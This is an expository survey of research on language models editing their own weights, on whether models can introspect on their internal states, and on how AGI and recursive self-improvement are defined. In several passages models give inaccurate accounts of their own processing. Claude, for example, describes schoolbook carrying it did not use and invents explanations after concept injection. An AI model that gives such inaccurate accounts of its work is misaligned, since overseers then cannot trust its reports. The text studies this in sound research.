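Claude's edit changed only the end of the computation, where the model turns its last hidden state into scores for the next token. It did not change layers 15 or 19. One part of the edit scaled all the scores, which has the same effect as raising the temperature. The other part adjusted the scores for the word "Wait" and for the marker that ends the model's reasoning.

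A higher temperature helps because a loop continues only as long as the model keeps choosing the expected next token. Suppose the expected token scores 5 higher than the only alternative. The model then chooses it 99.3% of the time, and has a 51% chance of following the loop for another 100 tokens. If the temperature doubles, the difference shrinks to 2.5, the model chooses the expected token 92.4% of the time, and the chance of 100 more tokens falls to 0.04%. Real loops can resume after an interruption, so the effect is smaller in practice.

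When Kundu tested scaling alone, it raised the MATH-500 score to between 20.9% and 22.1%, about a third of the gain from Claude's edits. On IFEval, it produced nearly all of the gain. A user who runs Qwen can get the same effect by changing the temperature setting, and many programs for running models also let users adjust the score of a particular token. For this fault, a fix that requires no knowledge of the model's inner layers did about as well as Astra's. Goworek and colleagues also cite a critic who found that the benefit of Astra's edit shrinks sharply under other sampling settings.

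Quite different edits produce the same large gain in the score, so the gain is weak evidence for Astra's diagnosis. The diagnosis could still be right, because a loop can have a cause in layer 15 and still be easy to interrupt at the output. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, described the work as Astra being surprisingly good at traditional interpretability research and not as "anything spooky".

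Qwen's fault was also convenient to work on, since it spoiled most answers, was easy to measure and could be fixed with a small change. *WeightBench* (2026), a benchmark for such edits, concludes that models still lack the precision to patch or compress large language models without severe side effects.

### A model that edits itself

The editor was far larger than the edited model in all of these experiments. Fan and colleagues instead had Qwen3.5-27B edit a copy of its own weights, with no help from a larger model.

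The rules excluded the easy fixes that Claude had used on the smaller Qwen. The software rejected any change to the final scaling step or the output layer, and any edit that only multiplied a whole matrix by one number. The instructions also forbade making the edited model stop early regardless of the problem. This left the interior of the network to edit. The editing model had 3,000 practice problems, and one of its tools computed W − αuuᵀW for any matrix, direction and strength it chose.

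In an early session, the model found that nearly all its finished answers were right and that it lost most points by running out of tokens. It compared its hidden states on finished and unfinished answers, found the largest difference in a late layer and weakened the corresponding direction in that layer. This mostly made results worse in its tests. After several more failures, it guessed that the behaviour might start in an earlier layer and removed 5% of a similar direction in layer 8. Accuracy on 490 held-out problems rose from 57.2% to 58.3%, a small gain that just reached statistical significance.

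The researchers then let the model compare up to four edits at once. Before the model submitted an edit, the software now tested it on reserved practice problems that the model could not see, and the model then decided whether to submit or withdraw it. The table lists all eight sessions. The third column gives the change in accuracy in the final check, in percentage points, and the last gives accuracy on the 490 problems, with eight answers to each.

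| Session | Edit | Check | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Faster forgetting in 7 layers | +2.5 | 57.8% |
| 2 | Five times a direction subtracted in layer 63 | +6.6 | 61.3% |
| 3, 4, 7 | None kept | | |
| 5 | Changed forgetting in 1 layer | +0.2 | withdrawn |
| 6 | Changed forgetting in 9 layers | +0.2 | withdrawn |
| 8 | Slightly faster forgetting in 48 layers | +2.5 | 63.8% |

"Forgetting" refers to a type of attention layer that keeps a running summary of the text and gradually discards old information. In session 8, the model raised one setting by the same amount in all 48 of these layers. It said this would make long reasoning get stuck less often, which fits the results. Session 2 used the formula with α = 5. Setting α to 1 would have removed the direction, so setting it to 5 reversed the direction and made it four times as strong.

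The gains in sessions 2 and 8 are very unlikely to be due to chance. On the same problems and seeds, the session 8 edit changed 439 answers from wrong to right and 182 from right to wrong. The model also deserves credit for withdrawing edits, since submitting every edit would have made it worse in some sessions.

As with the smaller Qwen, most of the improvement came from finishing more answers. In session 8, the share of answers that ran out of tokens fell by 7.5 points, from 33.6% to 26.1%, while accuracy rose by 6.6 points. In session 2, that share fell by 4.8 points and accuracy rose by 4.0. Only 5.6% of the original model's answers ended in a loop, so most of the unfinished answers were just too long for the limit of 16,384 tokens. A higher limit might have let the model finish many of them, but it would have required more computation per answer, which the edit avoids.

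### Repairing a damaged copy

When researchers damage a model deliberately, they know that a fault exists and where it is. Fan and colleagues overwrote eight rows of one output matrix in layer 30 with random numbers and gave the damaged copy to the intact model, telling it only that some values were corrupted.

The copy answered none of 200 held-out problems correctly. After a few wrong guesses, the model compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162 in any other matrix it examined. The model then limited every weight in the damaged matrix to 15 times the median and did the same in 19 matrices from the first layers, on the assumption that the damage was widespread. The repaired copy solved 33.0% of the problems, compared with 58.5% for the original model. It also recovered most of its ability to answer questions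 about images, which the model had never used in its tests.

The model located the fault but misjudged how far the damage extended. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged matrix, the copy solved 55.0%. The other 19 changes had lowered its score by 22 points, which the model could have discovered by testing the two parts separately.

The fault was also easy to find. Fan and colleagues first tried weaker noise, which barely affected how well the model worked. Only noise 200 times as strong as the normal variation of the weights broke it, and a simple search for outliers finds noise that strong. A fault that arose in training would not stand out, because the weights behind it would look like all the others.

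Smaller models from the same family failed at both tasks. The 2-billion-weight model wrote code that almost never ran, and wrote that it was a text model without weights to edit. The 4-billion-weight model tested its edits to itself 17 times, and the edited version solved nothing in any test. It kept adding changes, then withdrew them all at the end. The 9-billion-weight model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero. When it worked on its damaged copy, its code printed the statistic that identified the damaged matrix, but the model did not remark on it.

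Fan and colleagues conclude that self-editing emerges with scale. This is plausible but not established, because there was only one complete session per task at each of the smaller sizes. They also say that scale added "the experiment around the edit rather than the edit itself", meaning that only the largest model acted on its test results. If that is right, a small model should be able to improve itself when an ordinary program does the testing for it.

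### What happens when chance picks the edits

In *Self-WSP*, Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026) built such a system around Qwen3.5-0.8B, the model that Astra had repaired. The model picks one or two groups of weights from a list of 318, reads statistics about them and proposes a change in a fixed format. An outside program tests the change on two sets of practice problems. If the score improves, the edited weights replace the old ones, both for solving problems and for proposing the next edit.

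The best results came close to Astra's on GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 11.8% to 62.2%. On MATH-500, it rose from 7.0% to 32.2%. One successful edit changed only 16 numbers. But these figures come from the best of many runs. In runs the researchers had chosen beforehand, the average gains were 24.7 points on GSM8K and 7.7 on MATH-500.

The model's explanations show little sign of understanding. For an edit that produced one of the best results, it said it was undoing an accidental multiplication by −1.9795, but it multiplied the weights by that number again. Its entire justification for another edit was "The cost of one chair is $11", a sentence copied from its answer to a practice problem. Of the 11,580 edits it proposed, 69% were invalid, mostly because they repeated an earlier edit or broke a rule in the instructions.

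Ling and colleagues tested what determined the model's choices by changing the order of the list. When the list followed the order of the layers, 62% of the valid edits were to the first layer. When the order was random, only 2.9% were, slightly less than the layer's share of the list. The model had been choosing whatever came first. By luck, the first layer contains weights that control forgetting, and changing them helps this model.

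The researchers also replaced the model with a program that made random edits under the same rules. On GSM8K, the random program did as well as the model with the randomly ordered list; their best scores were 32.8% and 31.9%, respectively. On MATH-500, the model's best score was 17.3%, and the random program found no improvement until it had about 70% more attempts. The random program drew from all 318 groups, so it is not a fair comparison for the best results, which came from the list in layer order. A better control would make random edits to the first layer only.

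MIT had also published a simpler edit by Astra, which sets 256 columns of one matrix to zero. It scored 22.0% on GSM8K, about the same as the best of 352 random edits. Astra's main edit scored 66.9%, and the program that generated the random edits could not have produced it, because it depends on a direction computed from the model's activations. This is the best evidence that diagnosis contributed something beyond search, at least for a frontier model with a Python session and 20 hours.

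Fan and colleagues' experiment has no such control. Their model chose its edits more sensibly than the small Qwen did, since it measured its hidden states and usually abandoned what failed. But a random search over a few settings might also find a uniform change to the forgetting rate. The comparison would be easy to run, because the same software could test random values for those settings instead of the model's proposals.

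### Whether the gains accumulate

Fan and colleagues write that over eight sessions the accuracy of the model in use "only rises", but this depended on the order in which the edits happened to arrive. Each session started from the original weights, and each submitted edit replaced the previous one without any comparison between them. The three submitted edits scored 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%, and in any of the other five possible orders accuracy would have fallen at some point. Nobody has yet tested what happens when the edited model starts the next session.

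In Ling and colleagues' system, the edits build on each other. Some of the best models kept improving over many rounds, and one gained 6.8 points on MATH-500 from changing two numbers, but typical runs made little further progress. Short tests also let harmful edits through. With the randomly ordered list, more than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit lowered accuracy on problems outside the practice sets.

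For recursive self-improvement, the edited model would also have to be better at making the next edit. Ling and colleagues tested this with a system in which the original weights proposed every edit and the edited weights only solved problems. On average, it did about as well as the system in which the edited weights also proposed the next edits. The edits had made the model better at math but had not clearly improved its editing.

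## What a model can report about its own processing

In the weight-editing experiments, the model examined its own weights with the same tools it would use on any other network. Asking a model why it made a mistake would be much quicker, but the answer is useful only if it depends on what happened inside the model when it made the mistake. A model can also produce a plausible answer without drawing on that information.

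### Three sources of self-description

What a model states about itself can come from:

- Published facts. A model can correctly describe itself as a transformer because its training text contained that fact.
- Inference from its own outputs. A model that has written several strange replies can read them in its context window and conclude that something is wrong. Any other reader of the conversation could do the same.
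- Introspection. The internal state itself causes the report.

To isolate introspection, researchers change something inside the model and leave the text unchanged. An observer who sees only the text cannot detect the change, so if the model's report changes to match, the information came from inside the model.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for counting a model's report about its own state as introspection. The report must be accurate, it must change when the state changes, and the state must influence it without going through words the model has already written. Fourth, the model must register a fact about its state before putting it into words. If researchers stimulate the concept "love" while a model is answering a question about its thoughts, the model may write "I am thinking about" and then "love" only because that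 has become the most likely next word. Lindsey does not count this as introspection, though he acknowledges that his experiments give only indirect evidence on the fourth condition.

### How Claude adds two numbers

A model can describe its own arithmetic inaccurately. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku using circuit tracing, a method that follows how features inside a model influence one another. When the model adds 36 and 59, two paths work in parallel. One estimates the sum, and the other finds the last digit exactly, since 6 plus 9 ends in 5. If the estimate is between 88 and 97, only 95 fits both. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

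When asked how it got the answer, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing the 5, carrying the 1, and adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. That method is correct, but Claude had not used it. The explanation probably came from training text, which contains many explanations of carrying and none of Claude's circuits. Claude may have taken the question as a request to justify the answer, as a person might, but its reply would still not help anyone find a fault in the circuit.

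Other models don't seem to use the schoolbook method either. Kantamneni and Tegmark found in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* that three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix, and they propose that the models add by combining angles. On a ten-hour clock face, for example, nine hours after 6 is 5, the last digit of 6 + 9.

*The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, 2025) describes an error that models make in addition. They write the leading digit of a sum first, so they have to predict any carry from the right, and they look only one digit ahead to do it. In 147 + 255, the tens digits add up to 9, which gives no carry by itself. But 7 + 5 carries 1 into the tens, which makes 10 and changes the first digit of the answer from 3 to 4. A model that looks only at the tens can therefore start with 3 and get the sum wrong. Adding from right to left, as taught in school, rules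 out this error, so a model that reported using that method would mislead anyone looking for the cause.

### Predicting its own answers

A model that cannot describe its method may still be able to predict its answers. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested this with hypothetical questions. For example, the model had to give the second letter of what it would write if asked to continue the phrase "Near the summits of Mount". If it would write "Fuji", the correct reply is "u". The model had to reply without writing out its reasoning, and the researchers checked the reply by having it continue the phrase in a separate conversation.

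At first, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model in the same way on the first one's behaviour. The table shows how often each pair was right on new kinds of task.

| Model whose behaviour they predicted | Predicted by itself | Predicted by the other model |
|---|---|---|
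| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, but it predicted Llama's behavior less accurately than Llama did. With more examples, GPT-4o's accuracy levelled off at 35.2%, still below Llama's.

In a second experiment, the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of them to hypothetical questions. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour in 35.4% of cases and the old behaviour in 21.7%. A model that had only memorised facts about itself should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

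Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself. To predict the second letter of its answer "Fuji", for example, it would work out the word in its middle layers and pick out the letter in later ones. This would explain why the models could not predict the length of a long reply or the name of the main character in a story they would write, because one forward pass cannot simulate the hundreds needed to produce that text. It would also make the result less useful for repair, because a simulation gives the answer, which anyone could get by asking the original question, without revealing how the model arrives at it.

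Some models abandon a correct answer when a user asks "Are you sure?", a fault developers would like to know about. The advantage also disappeared here. Llama predicted whether it would do this with 74.5% accuracy, but GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, reached 76.5%.

*Looking Inward* compared models that differ in many ways, so a model may have predicted itself best only because no other model was as similar to it. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested this in 21 open-weight models by comparing each model's answers to questions about sentences with the probabilities it assigned to those sentences. A model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than expected from the similarity between models. However, these models had not been trained to predict themselves, and *Looking Inward* also found little ability before such training.

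### Describing learned habits

Models can also describe tendencies that nobody has described to them. In 2025 experiments by Jan Betley and colleagues, models learned to make risky choices or write insecure code from examples that did not describe either habit. When asked about its attitude to lotteries, a model trained on the risky choices called itself risk-seeking. Models trained on the insecure code reported that their code was insecure.

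In another study that Lindsey discusses, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make decisions using randomly chosen numbers for how much each feature of an option mattered. The model could then report these numbers fairly accurately without seeing any of its choices.

These reports concern lasting habits, and a model might have stored a fact such as "I take risks" when it learned the habit. A person who read the same training examples could reach the same conclusion, so the reports would not count as introspection under Binder and colleagues' definition, which excludes anything that follows from the training data. The reports could still help with debugging, because training data may run to trillions of tokens and developers rarely know which habits it has produced. But a model can know that it writes insecure code without knowing which weights are responsible.

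### Planting a concept

The most direct test changes the activations themselves. Anthropic's *Signs of introspection in large language models* (2025) announced it in October 2025, and Lindsey's paper gives the full procedure:

1. Record the model's hidden state just before it answers "Tell me about bread", and subtract the average hidden state for other words. The difference is a vector for the concept of bread.
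2. Tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its activations, and ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the vector to the hidden state in one layer while the model reads the question and writes its answer.
4. Count a success only if the answer is coherent, claims a detection, names the right concept, and makes the claim before mentioning the concept.

The order in the last step matters because a model that had already written "bread" could infer the injection from its own text.

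Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials when the injection was at the best strength and in the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one, which puts the true rate of false alarms below about 3%. The vectors did not make the model say "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general bias toward "yes" does not explain the results.

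Most trials failed. In one, with the concept "ocean", the model denied noticing anything but added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed". Strong injections led to confused or garbled text. The ability also depended on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept.

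Another experiment tested whether models consult their earlier states when they aren't asked to introspect. Lindsey put an unrelated word, such as "bread", into Claude's reply and then asked whether it had meant to say that. Claude normally called the word an accident. If he had injected the concept of bread before the word appeared, Claude more often said it had meant the word and invented a false explanation for it. Injecting the concept afterwards did not have this effect. Claude therefore seems to compare what it said with a record of what it had been about to say.

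### An alarm or an inspection

Lederman and Mahowald (2026) repeated the injection experiment with large open-weight models and found that the models often detected an anomaly but could not identify what had been injected. Their wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple".

A model that correctly reports an injection may not be able to distinguish it from other anomalies. In Lindsey's trials, the researchers either altered the activations or did nothing, so a model could succeed by detecting anything unusual. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) added a third kind of trial, in which the researchers left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a certain concept. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often reported these trials as injections. Even when the researchers offered "the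 prompt was manipulated" as a separate answer, both models failed to distinguish prompt manipulations from injections.

Singh and colleagues also set a stricter standard, which they explain with reflection in programming languages. An ordinary program uses the values in its memory, while a reflective program can also obtain descriptions of those values and act on them. Every language model uses its hidden states, but to introspect in this strong sense, a model must represent those states as its own. Accurate reports are not enough to show that a model does this, because a single rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size could be very accurate.

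An engineer does not need to apply that standard, because an alarm is useful even if it is a simple threshold. The confusion between prompts and injections is a more practical problem, because someone repairing an agent first has to find out whether the fault lies in the scaffold's prompt or in the model. These models could not tell the two apart, though Singh and colleagues think training could probably teach them to.

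A newer test asks for a location and so avoids the bias towards "yes" or "no". Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B nine short sentences and altered the hidden states for one of them. For every token t of that sentence, they replaced the hidden state hₜ with

hₜ + αrv,

where v is a direction of length one, r is the typical size of a hidden state in that layer, and α is the strength of the injection. The model then had to say which sentence had changed, and a linear probe made the same judgement from the hidden state at the position of the answer.

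With the injection in the first layer and α = 4, the released model was right 89.6% of the time and the probe 99.1%, compared with 11.1% for guessing. Very early in training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe reached 98.3% while the model's answers were still at chance. Even with random weights, the probe scored 37.2%. The injection evidently leaves a trace that is easy to find, so reporting it does not show that a model can inspect the rest of its computation. The model's ability was also fragile, with accuracy falling to 37.7% when Rubin and colleagues moved the injection to layer 6.

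### Training models to report

Training determines how a model talks about itself, so it could create an appearance of introspection or conceal a real ability. Macar, Yang and colleagues, in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, found that detection was strongest in models trained to act as assistants, and Lindsey found no useful detection in models without that training. If assistants had only learned to talk like introspective characters, that would explain their vivid language but not why they report injections on the trials that contain one. *Latent Introspection* (2026) supports the other possibility, that training conceals a real ability. An open Qwen model's output probabilities registered an injection even when the model denied it in its written answers.

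A little training can make the reports much more reliable. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights that learned to name injected concepts, including ones absent from its training. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Rivera and Africa reached up to 95.5% detection with no false alarms, and 71.2% correct identification of new concepts. Low scores in untrained models are therefore weak evidence that they can't access the information. But training may also build a detector for injected concepts that doesn't help with other questions about the model.

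In November 2025, Belinda Li, Jacob Andreas and others trained models to explain what a feature represents, what replacing certain activations would do, and which words of a prompt had influenced an answer. They used the results of interpretability experiments as the correct answers. The models could then answer some new questions of these kinds, and generally explained their own computations better than a different model did, even a more capable one. This is closer to debugging than naming a planted concept is, because a developer could check the explanation with a further experiment. However, errors in the interpretability experiments would carry over into the training answers.

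### What is available for report

The arithmetic example suggests that some processing is easier to report than the rest. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation, based mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Let h be the hidden state in a middle layer and h′ the final one. The researchers computed how h′ responds to small changes in h, and averaged this response over many positions in 1,000 texts to get a matrix J. They then multiplied Jh by the output matrix, which normally turns the final hidden state into scores for words. Words with high scores are those that h would, on average, make the model more likely to say, now or later.

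This "Jacobian lens" can reveal words the model never writes. Given "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Claude Opus 4.5 answered 49, and the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 in successive layers. Another prompt asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, and "spider" appeared in the lens. When the researchers replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6, so the word was a step in the model's reasoning as well as something it might say.

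The lens finds only a small part of the hidden state. When Gurnee and colleagues split each concept vector into the part the lens finds and the rest, the first part held only 6% to 7% of the variance. But swapping that part for another concept's put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest.

Much of a model's processing does not depend on what the lens shows. In one test, Claude read a Spanish passage, and researchers replaced the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said the passage was in French, but continued it in fluent Spanish when asked. In another test, Claude broke lines at the right width although the lens showed no numbers, and changing the character count in the lens did not change where the lines broke. When Claude was asked how long a line was, the count appeared in the lens, and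 changing it altered the answer.

Addition fits this pattern if the model can report the intermediate result 21 but not the circuits that computed it. That is an inference from two studies of different models. The lens also only covers concepts that have a single token, and exchanging small numbers often failed, so it may miss some of what a model could report. Most of the results concern Anthropic's own closed models, but Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, so outsiders can check the method.

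Training a model to give a certain account of itself can change how it behaves. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in conversations without interruptions, and largely reverted when they removed the concepts that the training had implanted. Such training may therefore make a model's new report accurate even if it would have been inaccurate before.

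### What introspection would add to debugging

Someone has to run a model and record its activations to see what happened in one particular answer, because the code and weights alone don't show it. An outside program can read all of those activations, so introspection gives the model no data that such a program lacks. In Rubin and colleagues' test, the outside program was also more accurate than the model itself.

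A model's self-report could add a shortlist of possible causes for a failure. Rubin and colleagues' probe needed 288 labelled examples and a precise question about which sentence had changed. A model that could report "I took the second date for the deadline" would supply a hypothesis that nobody had thought to test, and could do so during the task, from a single failure and without special tools. David Cox of IBM Research warns in Brodsky's *When AI models begin to notice their own thoughts* that the stories brains tell about their actions are not always accurate, and that machines may behave similarly. A self-report would therefore be a hypothesis to check by experiment. For a misread date, the check could be as simple as removing the second date and running the task again.

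A model's reports would probably help find some faults more than others. If the model reasons from a wrong intermediate result, that result may be in the small part of its state that it can put into words. If its addition circuit misses a carry, or a layer forgets too slowly, that part may contain no sign of the fault. Finding such faults would still take the kind of measurement that the weight-editing models used.

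An experiment could measure how much a model's explanations of its own failures help an agent repair it. Researchers would plant known faults in copies of a model and give the agent the failed answers, the weights and a fixed budget for tests. In one condition, the agent could also question the faulty copy about what it had done. In another, the agent would get explanations of the same failures from a different model that had seen only the text. If the faulty copy's explanations led to more repairs, they would contain information that the text did not.

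## What AGI would need, compared with what coding models do

Claude 3.5 Haiku added two numbers correctly but could not describe how it did so. A system might likewise be generally intelligent and know little about its own code and weights. Poor self-knowledge would then not be an obstacle to AGI, though it could still slow down a system that tries to improve itself.

### Good's argument

The statistician Irving John Good gave the classic argument for an intelligence explosion in 1965. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine would be better at it than its human designers and could design a machine better than itself, which could then do the same. Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent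 machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The definition supports only the first of these steps. For an explosion, each machine must make an improvement not much smaller than the last. If every generation is 10% more capable than the one before, ten generations make the system 2.6 times as capable. If the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, capability never rises more than about 21% above its starting point.

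Good's argument requires a machine that is skilled at designing machines. It does not require the machine to understand itself, since it could design its successor from scratch. Good did believe that people would need to understand more about the human brain or human thought before they could design the first such machine, which he expected to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry". He was right to expect neural networks, but developers have since built very capable ones while understanding little of how the trained weights work.

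### Seed AI

Self-knowledge has a larger part in the work of Yudkowsky (2002), in *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*. He used the term "seed AI" for an AI that people design for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement, and he described four stages in its understanding of code:

1. It rewrites code without changing the algorithm, as a compiler does when it makes a program faster. Yudkowsky did not count this as real understanding.
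2. It knows what a piece of code is for, and can therefore replace one algorithm with another that does the same job.
3. It can connect a simple measure of usefulness, such as how quickly it recalls a concept, to particular algorithms. This allows it to invent new algorithms and test them, though they may not be good ones.
4. It can connect a general theory of intelligence with what it observes of its own thinking, and both of these with its source code and stored data. It can then invent a new process that makes it more intelligent.

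Current coding models routinely manage the second stage. AlphaEvolve's search for faster kernels fits the third, because measured running time guided the invention of new rules. The fourth would require a model to connect its reports about its own thinking with its weights. Researchers have tested introspection and weight editing in separate experiments, but neither kind covers that connection.

Yudkowsky thought an AI could be intelligent without first understanding itself. He argued that seed AI brings benefits only once the system already has some intelligence, and he called recursive self-improvement "a consequence of seed AI, not a cheap way to achieve AI". He expected that people would make most of the improvements at first, while the AI worked on small parts of itself using clear measures that its programmers supplied. The work on kernels and short training runs looks much like this.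 By 2006, he had changed many of the opinions in the paper, as he told a mailing list, but its distinctions are still useful.

### Generality without self-knowledge

People show that general intelligence doesn't need self-understanding. A person can learn law, carpentry and chess without knowing what a neuron is. As Yudkowsky put it, people can think about their thoughts but not about individual neurons. Evolution produced human intelligence without understanding anything. Gradient training likewise improves a network whether or not the network has any knowledge of itself.

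Some of the researchers who popularised the term AGI in the 2000s included some self-understanding in its meaning. If they meant knowledge of one's own mechanism, people would not qualify as generally intelligent. Knowing what one can and cannot do is a weaker kind of self-knowledge and a more plausible requirement. People who know that they are bad at mental arithmetic use a calculator, and an agent that knows it often misreads dates can check them twice, even if neither knows the cause of the weakness.

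People have not improved themselves recursively in the way Good imagined. Human knowledge accumulates, and each discovery makes others easier, but human brains have stayed much the same. Yudkowsky called this weak self-improvement. In strong self-improvement, the gains also make the improver more intelligent. An AI system could therefore be as general as people are and still improve itself only weakly.

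Conversely, a system could do a large part of AI research without being general. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told the journalist Will Douglas Heaven that he did not expect systems "as smart as people in all ways" by 2028. According to a summary of Heaven's article, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, he argued that AI systems could transform the world without being that smart. CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that some companies use "recursive self-improvement" for any contribution by AI to better models, and others only for a fully autonomous process. The computer scientist John Thickstun points out that, in the broad sense, it has been happening for years, because people use each generation of models to write code for the next.

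Whether strong self-improvement needs understanding may depend mainly on how much computation it would take without it. Yudkowsky argued that a system which improves itself by simple search makes "an exponential investment for a linear improvement". If each further point on a test takes twice as much computation as the one before, the first ten points together take 1,023 times as much as the first alone. A designer who understands the system can skip most of the failed trials. They can also combine two changes that would each do harm alone, a combination that a search accepting one improvement at a time would miss.

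However, developers have partly made up for their own lack of understanding by spending more and more on computing power, and AI systems could do the same as long as someone pays for it. Understanding would then affect how quickly and cheaply the systems improve, and how well anyone can foresee the side effects.

### Definitions that can be checked

OpenAI's Charter, the company's statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard notes that this requires both a wide range of work and the autonomy to do it without a person directing every step. Programming is economically valuable work, but it is only one occupation among many. The definition does not mention self-knowledge. It is hard to check whether a system meets the definition because the Charter has no list of occupations and no rule for weighing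 them. Whether a system qualifies could depend on whether nursing and building work count.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without drawing on psychologists' research into it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as that of a well-educated adult. It scores AI systems on ten areas of ability from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of data on human test scores. Each area is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

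| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Programming is not on the list, and an educated adult who has never written code could score 100. Knowledge of one's own mechanism is not on the list either. The closest item is part of memory retrieval, which requires a system to avoid making up facts and therefore to notice when it does not know something. Hendrycks and colleagues say they want to measure human-level ability, not economic value. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that their definition excludes autonomous agency and leaves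 unclear whether answering prompts well is enough. A system could therefore reach 100 without meeting OpenAI's definition.

In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to the equal weights. A system that scores 90% on speed gets 9 points for it even if it cannot store new memories, although lasting memory seems much more important to general intelligence than speed. Scores below 100 are therefore ambiguous, since a total of 90 could mean small gaps everywhere or the complete absence of one essential ability.

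The forecasting site Metaculus needs criteria that can settle a prediction. For its question about the first general AI system, a single system has to:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person and may use text, images and audio;
- assemble a complicated model car from written instructions, given suitable robotic hardware;
- average at least 90% on a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, with at least 75% in every subject;
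- solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a collection of programming exercises, with its first program for each.

This definition tests coding directly, but the exercises are tiny compared with the port of Bun. The system must also be able to explain its reasoning. Metaculus says this requirement is meant to exclude a bundle of separate programs, each made for one of the four tasks, and not to test introspection. The site's question about "weakly general AI" requires no programming. None of these definitions requires a system to understand its own code or improve itself.

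### Deciding what to investigate

Research is economically valuable work, and recursive self-improvement would consist largely of research. In the kernel and speedrun tasks, agents had a number to improve. Researchers often have to decide for themselves what would answer a question, what evidence to collect and when to abandon an idea. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this work, in which an agent is given the central question of a good unpublished paper and the researchers who wrote the paper grade the result. The agent cannot find the answer online, and the graders have worked on the question for months.

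The two papers were submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One examined the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about how to warn users of a model for tabular data when new data differ from the data it was working with before. Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days in OpenClaw, a general-purpose scaffold. It had internet access, rented graphics processors and $3,000 for calls to the model.

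The agents did the engineering without help. They read the literature, repaired crashing processors, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Of the 11 colleagues Kirgis et al. had surveyed beforehand, 9 had wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors. But the human authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The graders thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones, but the agents gave up these ideas too easily. The agent working on tabular data tried and dropped six approaches within 14 hours, after small experiments. It spent the rest of its time defending the claim that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the graders, called this "a huge leap", because the failure of a few signals does not rule out all the others. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled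 on a method after five.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the results. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. To check whether OpenClaw had caused the failures, they repeated the tabular task with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own scaffold, Codex, and saw nearly all the same ones. Stronger models have come out since. People also gave the agents their research questions, so the experiment tested how well the agents chose hypotheses and evidence within a question, but not how well they chose questions.

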